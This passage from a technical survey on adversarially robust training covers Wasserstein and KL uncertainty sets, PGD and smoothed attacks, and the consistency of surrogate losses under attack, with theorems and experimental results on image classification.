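The guarantee covers all classifiers at once. Suppose that the attack and the tampered share stay within their budgets by a margin δ > 0, and that m balls of radius δ cover the data space. Then the worst-case loss over the set is at least the test loss, for every choice of parameters, with probability at least

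1 − (4/δ)^m · e^(−rn).

This bound does not depend on the number of parameters, which is useful for neural networks, but m grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. On the interval from 0 to 1 with δ = 0.1, five balls are enough, and 215 examples give 95% confidence at r = 0.1. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, so at the same r and δ the bound is informative only if m is below about 1,356. The previous section estimated the dimension of the images at 26. If they filled a cube of that dimension with sides of length 1, covering it in the ℓ∞ norm would take 5^26 balls, or about 1.5 × 10^18. The theorem therefore gives a reason to use the uncertainty set for images, but it does not provide a usable certificate.

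Bennouna and colleagues also partly explained robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy late in training. If the trained model and the attack against it form an equilibrium, the gap between test and training loss has two parts. The first is the ordinary overfitting gap on the attacked data. The second, which is never negative, is the extra damage an attack does when it targets the trained model instead of a model trained on another sample. Neural networks may not satisfy the equilibrium assumption.

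To train a network, they attacked each batch in the usual way and then solved a small convex problem for the weights of the attacked images. This step added less than 6% to the training time of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In their 2023 experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and ρ = 0, the robust test error after 200 epochs was 49.6%, compared with 53.9% for ordinary adversarial training. Stopping ordinary adversarial training early gave 46.9%, so the extra budget reduced the damage from training too long without beating the simpler remedy. (The guarantee requires ρ > 0, so it does not cover this experiment.)

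The method had a clearer advantage when several problems occurred together. In one test, the models trained on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training data, with random wrong labels on 10% of it, and faced Euclidean attacks of size 0.1 on the test images. The method's error was 36.6%, compared with 40.6% for ordinary adversarial training and 52.2% for training without any defence. On clean data, its 9.0% error equalled that of a KL ball, and with wrong labels but no attack, its 25.3% error equalled that of a total variation ball. Both balls are special cases of the method's uncertainty set, so the benefit in these two cases came from choosing the right budgets on validation data rather than from combining them.

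### A finite-order ball with a KL budget

Liu, Wang and colleagues replace the Lévy–Prokhorov step with a Wasserstein ball of finite order p. Their set contains every Q for which some P′ satisfies W_p(Pₙ, P′) ≤ ε and KL(P′‖Q) ≤ r. They don't need a separate budget ρ, because in a bounded space a W_p ball already allows a small share of the mass to move anywhere.

The main theorem of Liu, Wang and colleagues still concerns the pointwise attack. For any σ > 0, the adversarial risk under the true distribution with budget ε is at most the worst-case loss over the set with the larger Wasserstein radius ε + σ. This bound holds with a probability of the same form as before, with δ = (σ/(D + 1))^p, where D is the diameter of the data space. They acknowledge that the condition on r is demanding, but argue that it is practical because images have a low intrinsic dimension. However, the calculation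 above shows that even 26 dimensions are far too many. Their δ is also smaller than 0.1 for any realistic σ, which makes the covering number even larger.

The experiments use p = 1 and r = 0.1. An approximate W1 attack first perturbs the images in a batch, and their weights are then found by solving a convex problem. The table compares this 2025 method and the 2023 method of Bennouna and colleagues with ordinary adversarial training, using the previous section's figures for the latter. It shows robust test accuracy in percent under the same PGD attack, at its peak and after the last epoch.

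| Data and network | Ordinary (W∞) | 2023 method (W∞ and KL) | 2025 method (W1 and KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 52.9 → 45.2 | 51.2 → 47.3 | 52.0 → 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 55.6 → 48.8 | 52.5 → 48.5 | 53.9 → 51.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 29.4 → 21.9 | 28.4 → 21.2 | 29.0 → 23.1 |

The 2025 method has the smallest decline and the highest final accuracy in all three cases. But its decline is smaller partly because its peak is lower than ordinary training's in every case. Someone who can stop training at the right moment gets more robust accuracy without the KL budget.

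The improvement shrinks under stronger attacks. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 41.6% for ordinary adversarial training, 42.0% for the 2023 method and 44.1% for the 2025 method. The 2023 method's lead over ordinary training, about two points under the weaker attack, almost disappears. Training with the approximate W1 attack alone, with no KL budget, gives 42.8%, so about half of the 2025 method's lead comes from the change of training attack.

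A larger r reduces overfitting further but lowers clean accuracy, from 84.8% at r = 0 to 80.4% at r = 0.2, so Liu, Wang and colleagues chose r = 0.1.

### Intersecting balls for logistic regression

Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, use W∞ for the attacker and W1 for sampling error. In logistic regression the score is linear, βᵀx, so the worst perturbation has an exact formula. With labels y of −1 or 1, an attack of size ε turns the loss into

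ln(1 + exp(−y·βᵀx + ε‖β‖*)),

where ‖β‖* is the dual norm of β. The method minimizes the worst mean of this loss over a W1 ball around the sample. A label change costs a finite amount κ, so the ball can also correct errors in the label proportions. The whole problem is convex, and standard software can solve it.

In high dimensions, a W1 ball must be large to contain the true distribution. Selvi and colleagues shrink the set by intersecting a ball of radius s₁ around the sample with a ball of radius s₂ around auxiliary data, such as synthetic records or data from a related source. The intersection contains the true distribution if both balls do. The balls intersect whenever s₁ + s₂ is at least the W1 distance between the two datasets. For example, if the datasets are 0.3 apart, balls of radius 0.1 around the sample and 0.2 around the auxiliary data both contain the mixture with two thirds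 of its weight on the sample and one third on the auxiliary data.

Finding the worst case over the smaller set, the intersection, is NP-hard even with one example in each dataset, so Selvi and colleagues solve a convex approximation that never understates the worst-case loss. The approximation can also leave out the auxiliary data when they do not help. For distributions with light tails and suitable radii, the intersection contains the true distribution with high probability, which makes the worst-case loss an upper bound on the true loss. More auxiliary data cannot remove the distance between the two sources, so the method is meant for small samples.

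In tests on ten small public datasets with Euclidean attacks of size 0.05, the intersection gave the lowest mean test error on all ten, but the gains varied widely. On one dataset, the error fell from 21.5% with adversarial training alone to 11.8% with one W1 ball and 9.0% with the intersection. On a spam dataset, it fell only from 10.2% to 9.8%, and the auxiliary data contributed almost nothing.

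Another test used 1,000 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with 1,000 images by other writers as auxiliary data. Under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, ordinary logistic regression misclassified every test image. Adversarial training reduced the error to 2.60%, one W1 ball to 2.20% and the intersection to 1.95%. Most of the protection against attacks came from adversarial training, which is the W∞ part, and the other two steps reduced the error slightly further by correcting for the limited data.

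### One budget for reweighting and movement

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, let the attacker reweight the sample first and then move it, and charge both steps to a single budget. For a φ-divergence D and a transport cost C, they define

D^c(Q‖P) = inf over η of { D(η‖P) + C(η, Q) },

where η is the reweighted distribution. The uncertainty set contains every Q for which this sum is at most r. If movement is free up to ε and infinitely expensive beyond it, the set contains everything within W∞ distance ε of some reweighting in the φ-divergence ball. With KL as the divergence, the worst expected loss is then

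inf over λ > 0 of { λr + λ ln E_P[exp(ℓ_ε/λ)] },

and the worst weights are proportional to exp(ℓ_ε/λ). In the four-point example with ε = 0.5, r = 0.1 and the hinge loss, the attacked inputs get weights of about 0.40, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.11, and the mean loss rises from 0.775 to 1.00.

Birrell and Ebrahimi added this reweighting to several existing training methods. They report improvements against AutoAttack of 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100.

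In 2026, Birrell and Shen proved statistical guarantees for such methods. Without reweighting, their theorem covers the hard W∞ limit, which the central limit theorems in the previous section exclude. Let R and Rₙ be the lowest worst-case risks that a given family of models can reach on the true distribution and on a sample of size n. If all losses lie between 0 and β and change at a bounded rate as the input moves, then for every t > 0

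Prob( R − Rₙ ≥ 2Dₙ + t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²/β²),

and the same holds for Rₙ − R. The term Dₙ measures the complexity of the family and shrinks to zero as n grows, provided the family is not too rich. The jumps in the previous section do not contradict this result. On the two parallel segments, a classifier with no risk on the sample must switch labels more and more abruptly as the sample grows, which the bounded rate rules out.

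With β = 1 and 10,000 examples, t = 0.012 gives 95% confidence, so Dₙ matters more. Suppose a family with k parameters needs (1/u)^k models to approximate all the others within u. Then 2Dₙ is about 21·√(k/n), and the bound is uninformative until there are more than roughly 450 examples per parameter. That is feasible for a small logistic regression but not for a network with millions of parameters.

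When the attacker can also reweight data, Birrell and Shen's theorem requires a finite cost for every move that keeps the label. This excludes the hard W∞ limit but allows soft versions, in which the cost is zero up to ε and grows increasingly fast beyond it. The theorem is still a stronger kind of result than the upper bounds on test loss from Bennouna and colleagues and from Liu, Wang and colleagues, because it shows that the optimal value on the sample converges to the optimal value on the true distribution.

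### When the extra budgets are worth having

For the zero-one loss, adding a KL or replacement budget to a W∞ ball changes the reported error but not the choice of classifier. A replacement budget of 0.1 raises every classifier's adversarial risk by 0.1, up to a maximum risk of 1. A KL budget converts adversarial risk to worst-case error by the same increasing function for every classifier, so the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk on the sample remains the best. The budgets affect training only through a surrogate loss, where they put more weight on the examples with the highest loss under attack. These examples may be informative ones near the decision boundary, or they may be mislabeled.

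Each budget also needs a value. The attacker's strength determines ε, and someone who knows how the data were collected may be able to estimate ρ. There is no comparable guide for r, because the values the theorems require for images are far too large to use. Selvi and colleagues choose two radii and the label cost κ by cross-validation, from a grid of up to 363 combinations. Guarantees for budgets fixed in advance don't apply directly to budgets chosen from the data.

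With plenty of data, it is simpler to hold out one set of examples to decide when to stop training and another to measure the finished model's robust accuracy. The case for the combined sets is strongest when data are scarce or partly corrupted, as in the experiments with a quarter of CIFAR-10 or with 1,000 digits.

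## How are models trained against the worst distribution in the ball?

Most methods attack each example in a batch with a few gradient steps and then update the model on the perturbed examples. By the identity from the second section, the worst distribution in the W∞ ball around n training examples comes from the worst point near each example. Training therefore has to solve

min over θ of (1/n) Σ max { ℓ_θ(z′) : d(zᵢ, z′) ≤ ε }.

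Once the inner maxima are known, each update in the outer minimization can treat the perturbed examples as ordinary training data, even though the worst points will move when θ changes. This is because, by Danskin's theorem, if z* is the only worst point near an example, the gradient of the example's worst-case loss with respect to θ equals the gradient of ℓ_θ(z*) with z* held fixed.

### Finding the worst point is NP-hard

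As the fourth section mentioned, the inner maximization is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero.

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show the difficulty. Let the clean input be the origin, let every coordinate move by up to 1, and let the loss increase with the score

Σ |xᵢ| − |Σ aᵢxᵢ|,

where a₁, …, a_d are positive whole numbers. Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, so 2d + 2 hidden units suffice. The score never exceeds d. It reaches d only if every xᵢ is 1 or −1 and the signed numbers aᵢxᵢ add up to zero, which means that the aᵢ split into two groups with equal totals. Deciding whether such a split exists is a classic NP-complete problem. For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, the split of 3 against 1 + 2 gives a maximum of 3. For 3, 1 and 1 there is no split, and the maximum is 8/3, at the point (2/3, −1, −1).

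NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, so the worst point may still be easy to find for a particular trained network. No known method finds it quickly for every network.

### Projected gradient descent

If the loss is linear in the input and the budget is in the ℓ∞ norm, the worst point is a corner of the cube around the clean input. The signs of the gradient determine which corner. The fast gradient sign method uses this solution for any network, moving every coordinate by ε in the direction that locally raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

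1. Start at the clean input, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Add a step size τ to every coordinate with a positive gradient, and subtract τ from every coordinate with a negative one.
4. Return any coordinate that is now more than ε from its clean value to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

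The attack uses gradient ascent to increase the loss. With ten ascent steps, each training update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

PGD can stop at a peak that isn't the highest in the ball. Suppose the clean input is 0, ε = 1, and the loss at 0 is 0.6. To the right, the loss rises to 1 at the point 0.4 and then falls. To the left, it falls to 0.4 at −0.2 and then rises to 2 at −1. With step size τ = 0.1, PGD from the clean input reaches 0.4 in four steps and stays near it, so it finds a worst-case loss of 1 instead of 2. A uniformly random start leads to the higher peak only if it is left of −0.2, which happens with probability 0.4. With five random starts, the probability of finding the higher peak at least once is 92%, but this takes five times as much computation.

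A model update based on the lower peak reduces the loss near 0.4 but may leave the loss at −1 unchanged, so the training objective can fall while the true adversarial risk stays the same.

### The attack as a flow of probability mass

*Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) describes what PGD does as its steps become very small. The paper studies paths that never exceed speed 1 and lower a quantity called the energy as fast as this speed limit allows. If the energy is x²/2 and the path starts at 1, it moves at constant speed, reaches 0 at time 1 and stops. An ordinary gradient flow slows down as the slope flattens, so it approaches 0 without reaching it.

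For an attack, the energy is the negative of the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of length ε along such a path. Weigand and colleagues prove that if the gradient of the loss is Lipschitz continuous, some subsequence of the PGD attacks converges to such a path as τ shrinks. With an ℓ∞ budget, this holds even after the attack reaches the edge of the ball. For other norms, they prove it only up to a total path length of ε, which keeps the attack inside the ball without projection. The limit need not be unique. For example, if the loss depends on only one coordinate, the others can change or stay fixed without affecting how fast the loss rises.

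Under the W∞ distance, a moving distribution raises the expected loss as fast as possible exactly when almost all of its mass follows these paths. By time ε, no mass has moved farther than ε, so the distribution is still in the W∞ ball. In the corresponding W2 flow, mass moves at a speed proportional to the local gradient, as in the small W2 attacks of the fourth section.

PGD therefore approximates a flow in the space of distributions, although it handles each input separately. The flow shares PGD's weakness of stopping at local maxima. In the example with two peaks, all the mass that starts at 0 ends up at 0.4.

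### What a weak attack costs the learner

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, bound the effect of imperfect attacks on the trained model. They work with a penalized W2 attacker, but the argument also holds for the hard W∞ limit. Let F(θ) be the adversarial risk, and let e_t be the amount by which the attack at update t falls short of it. If the loss is convex in θ and its gradients have length at most L, then after T updates with a suitable step size the average θ̄ of the parameters satisfies

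F(θ̄) − min F ≤ L·R/√T + (1/T) Σ e_t,

where R is the distance from the initial parameters to the best ones.

If the perturbed points of one update are held fixed, the average loss on them is convex and never exceeds F. Its tangent at the current parameters is therefore a lower bound on F everywhere, and at those parameters it is below F by exactly e_t. Gradient descent on exact tangents would give the first term of the bound, and the errors e_t add the second.

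With L = R = 1, the first term is 0.01 after 10,000 updates. If the attack falls 0.2 short of the worst-case loss on average, the bound stays above 0.2 however long training lasts. A neural network's loss is not convex in θ. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold near a local minimum but do not prove it.

Exchanging perturbed points between inputs also improves the attack, because it can reduce the total transport cost without changing the loss. Under W∞, such an exchange doesn't help, because the constraint already allows every move within ε.

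### Replacing the maximum with a gradient penalty

For a small budget ε, one can skip the inner search and minimize the expansion from the fourth section, which is the clean loss plus ε times the mean of g, where g is the dual norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2021) proves that the error of this expansion is of order ε², uniformly over all parameters, if the second derivatives of the loss are bounded.

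Under W∞, a Taylor expansion shows that if the loss's second derivatives are at most C, the loss anywhere in the ball differs from its linear approximation by at most Cε²/2. A model that minimizes the penalized loss therefore has an adversarial risk within Cε² of the lowest possible value. With C = 10, this margin is about 0.01 for ε = 8/255 but about 2 for ε = 0.45. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, because their loss has kinks.

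García Trillos and García Trillos note that the W∞ penalty suits stochastic gradient methods because it is a plain average over the data, so a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. For finite orders above 1, the penalty involves a root of an average, so averaging the penalties from separate batches does not generally give the full penalty. Training with either penalty requires double backpropagation, which differentiates the loss first with respect to the input and then with respect to the parameters.

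### Spreading the attack over each ball

For larger budgets, Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, change the inner problem so that random sampling can solve it. Their attacker chooses a distribution over the ball around each clean point and pays a penalty for concentrating it. Let γ₀ be the coupling that spreads the mass of every clean point uniformly over its ball. The attacker solves

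sup over γ of { E_γ[ℓ(z′)] − η·D_φ(γ‖γ₀) },

where γ ranges over couplings that start from P and move no mass farther than ε. The φ-divergence from the previous section measured how much an attacker reweights the data. Here the data keep their weights, and the divergence measures how unevenly the attack covers each ball.

To derive the dual, take one clean point and let w be the density of the attack relative to the uniform distribution on the ball. The attacker maximizes the mean of wℓ − ηφ(w) over nonnegative w with mean 1. With a multiplier μ for the condition on the mean, the problem becomes

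E_P[ inf over μ of { μ + E_u[ (ηφ)*(ℓ(u) − μ) ] } ],

where u is uniform on the ball around the clean point and (ηφ)*(s) is the largest value of st − ηφ(t) over t ≥ 0. The attacker now searches for one number μ per example instead of a worst point in many dimensions. Wang and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same value for every measurable loss on a space such as ℝ^d.

With φ(t) = t ln t − t + 1, the entropic case, the best μ has a formula, and the worst-case loss of each example becomes

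η ln E_u[ exp(ℓ(u)/η) ].

The density of the attack at u is proportional to exp(ℓ(u)/η), so a smaller η concentrates the attack near the highest losses. Take the loss f(z) = z on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, where the true maximum is 0.5. At η = 0.1, the attack has a mean loss of 0.40, and subtracting the penalty of 0.13 gives a smoothed value of 0.27. 63% of the attack's mass lies within 0.1 of the right end. At η = 0.01, the smoothed value rises to 0.45.

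The smoothed value never exceeds the true maximum, so a low value doesn't certify that a model is robust. As η goes to zero, the smoothed value approaches the maximum for a continuous loss, but it may not for the zero-one loss. If a classifier errs at only one point of the ball, a uniformly drawn u almost never hits that point, so the smoothed error is 0 while the worst-case error is 1.

A quadratic φ puts no mass on points with a loss below μ and avoids the very large exponentials that a small η produces, but it requires a numerical search for μ. In the example with η = 0.1, the quadratic attack uses only the right 45% of the interval, and its value is 0.25. Wang and colleagues recommend either the entropic or the quadratic version.

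A small network with one input between −5 and 5 illustrates the method. The loss has many local maxima, and its linear approximation at 0 leads to the wrong one. As η falls, the entropic attack concentrates near the true worst point, close to 5.

### Three penalties for small budgets

As ε and η both shrink to zero, the loss that the smoothed attack adds depends on their ratio. Let b be uniform on the unit ball, so ∇ℓ·b is the slope of the loss in a random direction.

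| Ratio ε/η | Approximate addition to the mean clean loss |
|---|---|
| Grows without limit | ε·E_P[g] |
| Tends to a constant C (entropic case) | (ε/C)·E_P[ ln E_b exp(C·∇ℓ·b) ] |
| Tends to 0 | ε²/(2η·φ″(1))·E_P[ Var_b(∇ℓ·b) ] |

The top row is the gradient penalty of the hard W∞ problem, because η is too small to matter. In the bottom row, the attack stays close to uniform and the penalty depends on how much the slope varies between directions. The middle row interpolates between the two. Wang and colleagues state all three results with an error of o(ε), which in the bottom row can be as large as the penalty. However, their proof bounds the error from linearizing the loss by a multiple of ε², which is negligible next to ε²/η.

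For f(z) = z and ε = 0.5, the gradient penalty is 0.5 and the smoothed value at η = 0.01 is 0.45. At η = 1, the variance formula gives 0.042 and the smoothed value is 0.041.

The image and pricing experiments below use η = 2ε, a ratio of 0.5. For a one-dimensional loss, this setting adds only 8% of what a hard attack would add when the slope is 1, and 54% when the slope is 10. So η affects the strength of the attack as well as how easy it is to compute.

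### Sampling the attack

To train with the entropic version, one can draw m points uniformly around each example, weight each point in proportion to exp(ℓ/η), and update the model with the weighted average of the gradients. The estimate is biased because the expected logarithm of a sample average does not equal the logarithm of the true mean. Increasing m reduces the bias but requires more computation.

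Wang and colleagues reduce this computation with a multilevel estimator. It draws a random level k, with higher levels less likely, and samples 2^k points. It computes the gradient from all the points, subtracts the average of the gradients from the two halves (except at level 0, where there is only one point), and divides by the probability of the level. On average, the corrections from all levels add up to the gradient from the largest sample. With levels up to 7, the estimator has the same bias as using 128 points but uses only about four on average.

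If the loss is convex in θ, this method needs on the order of δ⁻² samples, up to logarithmic factors, to get within δ of the lowest regularized risk. The simple estimator needs about δ⁻³. For smooth non-convex losses, the entropic version needs about δ⁻⁴ samples to find parameters where the gradient is at most about δ. At δ = 0.01, these orders are 10⁴, 10⁶ and 10⁸. They do not depend on the size of the dataset. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization*, Piat, Fadili and colleagues also combine entropic regularization with random sampling, and prove that their algorithm converges without convexity assumptions.

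These rates leave out constants that can be very large in high dimensions. Suppose the loss is the average of d pixel values, each of which can move between −0.5 and 0.5. The maximum loss is 0.5 for every d. With η = 0.1, the smoothed value is 0.27 for one pixel but only 0.0005 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel. Raising it back to 0.27 would require dividing η by 784. Even then, an estimate from samples would be too low, because the best of 128 uniform points has a loss of only about 0.027. A single gradient sign step reaches the maximum of 0.5. The effect is weaker when a few pixels dominate the gradient, but uniform sampling is still a poor way to find the worst perturbation of an image.

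### Experiments with the smoothed attack

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of small greyscale images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). They trained networks for 30 epochs with ε = 0.45 and η = 0.9, and compared them with networks trained normally and networks trained adversarially using one-step or 15-step gradient attacks. The smoothed method had the lowest error under random noise and PGD attacks, and did especially well against large perturbations.

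Because the smoothed attack is mild at these settings, its advantage may come from easier training rather than from finding worse points than PGD does. The tests did not include colour photographs or a stronger evaluation such as AutoAttack, so they do not show that the method would beat PGD training on CIFAR-10.

A second experiment used reinforcement learning to train a program, by trial and error, to balance a pole on a moving cart. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action from the state that follows it. The robust version instead uses a smoothed minimum of the estimates over a small box of states around that next state. Wang and colleagues changed the physics after training. The table gives mean scores over ten runs, where higher is better.

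| Environment | Ordinary Q-learning | Robust Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 469 | 487 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 188 | 394 |
| Pole half as long | 356 | 443 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 271 | 418 |

The robust version lost much less when the physics changed, and did slightly better even when nothing changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the perturbations made the program explore more. They did not compare their method with a hard W∞ limit, so the result supports robust training in general rather than the smoothing.

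An experiment on personalized pricing compares the smoothed method with the hard version. The seller sets a price from ten customer characteristics, which the attacker may perturb. Across 50 trials for each sample size, the smoothed method earned more than the hard version, which generally did worse than ordinary training. Wang and colleagues attribute the hard version's poor results to the one-step attack they used to approximate the hard problem. But the hard limit at the same ε also describes a much stronger attacker, so even an exact solution might have been too cautious.

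### Losses that compare clean and perturbed predictions

Many training methods keep the pointwise attack but use a different loss. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, bring several of them into one distributional problem. All of them start from a clean loss and add a robustness term, multiplied by a constant β:

- PGD training adds the cross-entropy at the worst perturbed input.
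- TRADES adds the largest KL divergence between the perturbed and the clean prediction.
- MART multiplies that divergence by one minus the clean probability of the true label, and adds an extra term to the clean loss for confidence in a wrong label.

Suppose there are two labels, and an attack lowers the probability of the true one from 0.9 to 0.6. With β = 1, the robustness terms are 0.51 for PGD training, 0.31 for TRADES and 0.03 for MART. If the attack instead lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, the TRADES term falls to 0.18 but the MART term rises to 0.07. So MART puts more weight on examples that the model is unsure about even without an attack.

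The usual distributional problem doesn't cover TRADES or MART, because its loss depends only on the perturbed point. Bui and colleagues therefore represent each example as a triple (x, x, y) with two copies of the input. They assign infinite transport cost to moving the second copy or changing the label, so the attacker can move only the first copy, and the loss can compare the two. If the cost of moving the first copy is zero up to distance ε and infinite beyond it, the attacker is limited to a W∞ ball of radius ε, and the problem reduces to the standard methods.

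With a finite cost instead, the attacker has an average budget. Bui and colleagues report that these softer versions are more robust than the standard ones. The standard methods are the W∞ versions, so the improvement must come from the softer limit or from how the new algorithms implement it. The W2 fine-tuning by Bai and colleagues is another softer version of TRADES.

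## Does a low worst-case loss mean few worst-case errors?

A low enough worst-case cross-entropy guarantees few worst-case errors. When a classifier makes an error, it gives some other label at least as much probability as the true one. The true label then has a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy on that example is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. The worst-case error over any Wasserstein ball is therefore at most the worst-case cross-entropy over that ball divided by 0.693. For example, a worst-case loss of 0.07 guarantees a worst-case error of at most about 10%. Once the loss reaches 0.693, the bound is uninformative because it reaches 100%.

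When the classes overlap under attack, no classifier can bring the loss close to zero. One question is then whether pushing the loss towards its minimum does the same for the error. A separate question, for someone choosing between two trained models, is whether the one with the lower worst-case loss also makes fewer worst-case errors.

### Consistency without an attacker

Suppose there are two labels, and the classifier predicts "positive" when its score f(x) is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. The surrogate loss is φ(f(x)) for a positive input and φ(−f(x)) for a negative one. Cross-entropy corresponds to φ(α) = ln(1 + e^(−α)).

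A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every data distribution and any sequence of classifiers whose expected loss approaches the lowest possible value, the error also approaches its lowest possible value. Both lowest values are taken over all measurable functions f, not just those some network can represent.

Without an attacker, one can choose the best score for each input separately. If a share η of the data at x is positive, a score of α has the expected loss

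C_φ(η, α) = η·φ(α) + (1 − η)·φ(−α).

With the hinge loss and η = 0.7, the expected loss is lowest at α = 1, so the prediction is "positive", the more likely label. By a classical result, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope. When η = 1/2, the best score can be 0, but this does no harm because either label is wrong half the time.

### How convex losses fail under attack

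An attacker can exploit scores near 0, because a tiny change in the score can change the label. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss of this form is consistent under attack. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) adapted their counterexample to a simple distribution in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. Both classes are equally common and uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and ε = 2, so the attacker can move any input to any point of the interval.

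Both labels are equally likely everywhere, so even without an attack the expected loss at a point with score α is ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α). By convexity, this is at least φ(0). A score of 0 everywhere has a loss of φ(0), and the attacker cannot raise it because every input has the same score. The zero score therefore minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk. It labels every input negative, so its error is 1/2, which is also the lowest possible.

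If the score is instead 1/n at the single point 0 and −1/n everywhere else, the attacker moves every negative input to 0 and every positive input away from it, so every input becomes an error. But the loss of each input is only φ(−1/n), so the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, φ(0), as n grows, while the error stays at 1. At n = 100, the cross-entropy is 0.698, compared with a minimum of 0.693, and the error is 1 instead of 1/2.

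Here, only classifiers that approach the exact minimizer fail, not the minimizer itself. Training produces such classifiers, so checking the minimizer alone is not enough.

Even without an attacker, minimizing a convex loss can fail to minimize the error if a tie (a score of 0) counts as an error for both labels, as some earlier papers assumed. Meunier and colleagues show this with a single input that is equally likely to have either label. A score of 0 minimizes the loss there, but under that convention its error is 1 instead of 1/2.

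### The minimax theorem for surrogate losses

The third section described a game in which the learner wants few errors and the attacker chooses distributions from W∞ balls around the two classes. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* proves the corresponding result for surrogate losses. Let C*_φ(η) be the lowest value of C_φ(η, α) over all scores α. Then

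lowest adversarial surrogate risk = max { E[ C*_φ(η(x)) ] : W∞(P₀, Q₀) ≤ ε, W∞(P₁, Q₁) ≤ ε },

where x is a perturbed input and η(x) is the share of the mass at x that is positive after the attack. The learner therefore loses nothing by moving first. The theorem holds for losses that are nonnegative, non-increasing and lower semicontinuous, and that tend to 0 as the score grows. A best attack always exists, and so does a best score function if scores may be infinite.

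For the error count, C* is the smaller of η and 1 − η. For the hinge loss it is twice that, so the lowest adversarial hinge risk is always twice the lowest adversarial error. For cross-entropy, C* is the entropy −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η).

The game's four-point example has negative inputs at 0 and 3, positive inputs at 1 and 6, and ε = 0.5. The best attack merges the inputs at 0 and 1, which make up half the data. The lowest error is 0.25, the lowest hinge risk is 0.5, and the lowest cross-entropy is 0.5 × ln 2 ≈ 0.347.

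Convex losses fail in this example too, although the budget is much smaller than the spread of the data. Let the score be −1 near 3 and 1 near 6. Around the other two inputs, let it be 0.01 from −0.5 up to 0.5, and −0.01 from 0.5 to 1.5. This classifier mislabels the inputs at 0 and 1 even without an attack, so its error is 0.5, twice the lowest adversarial risk. But its adversarial hinge risk is 0.505, only 1% above the minimum.

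The minimax paper also proves that a best attack on the surrogate risk is the strongest possible attack against every classifier that minimizes this risk. This may help explain transfer attacks, in which an adversarial example made for one network also fools another. But the result applies to exact minimizers over all functions, so it is only suggestive for trained networks.

### Losses that remain consistent

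For continuous losses that also satisfy the conditions above, Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a loss is consistent under attack for every data distribution if and only if

inf over α of { ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) } < φ(0).

In other words, when both labels are equally likely, some nonzero score must give a lower expected loss than a score of 0. The table shows whether each of five losses meets this condition.

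| Loss φ(α) | φ(0) | Lowest ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) | Consistent under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − α) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−α)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^α) | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(α − 1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ρ-margin with ρ = 1, min(1, max(0, 1 − α)) | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

All five losses are consistent without an attacker. Meunier and colleagues had shown that shifted losses such as the fourth satisfy a weaker, pointwise version of consistency, and conjectured that they were fully consistent. The 2023 theorem confirmed the conjecture.

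The proof uses the best attack from the minimax theorem. If a classifier's surrogate risk is close to the minimum, its scores must be nearly optimal on almost all of the attacked data. Under the condition above, scores in some interval around 0 are never nearly optimal, so almost all of the classifier's scores lie outside that interval. The attack must also raise this classifier's loss nearly as much as any attack can. So few inputs with clearly correct scores after the attack can have an error within the attacker's reach, because moving them there would raise the loss by a fixed amount.

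The ρ-margin loss comes with a stronger guarantee. For every classifier f,

adversarial error of f − lowest adversarial error ≤ adversarial ρ-margin risk of f − lowest such risk.

The ρ-margin loss is never below the error count, and the lowest possible values of the two are equal. So if training gets within 0.03 of the lowest ρ-margin risk, the adversarial error is within 3 percentage points of the best possible. Getting that close is difficult because the loss is not convex, and it is flat for all negative scores, so a misclassified example provides no gradient.

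### Consistency for one distribution

A loss that is inconsistent for some distributions may still be consistent for the one at hand. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) shows that if the data have a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent under attack for a given distribution if and only if the learner's best region is unique up to degeneracy. This means that for any two best regions, every region that contains their intersection and lies inside their union is also a best region.

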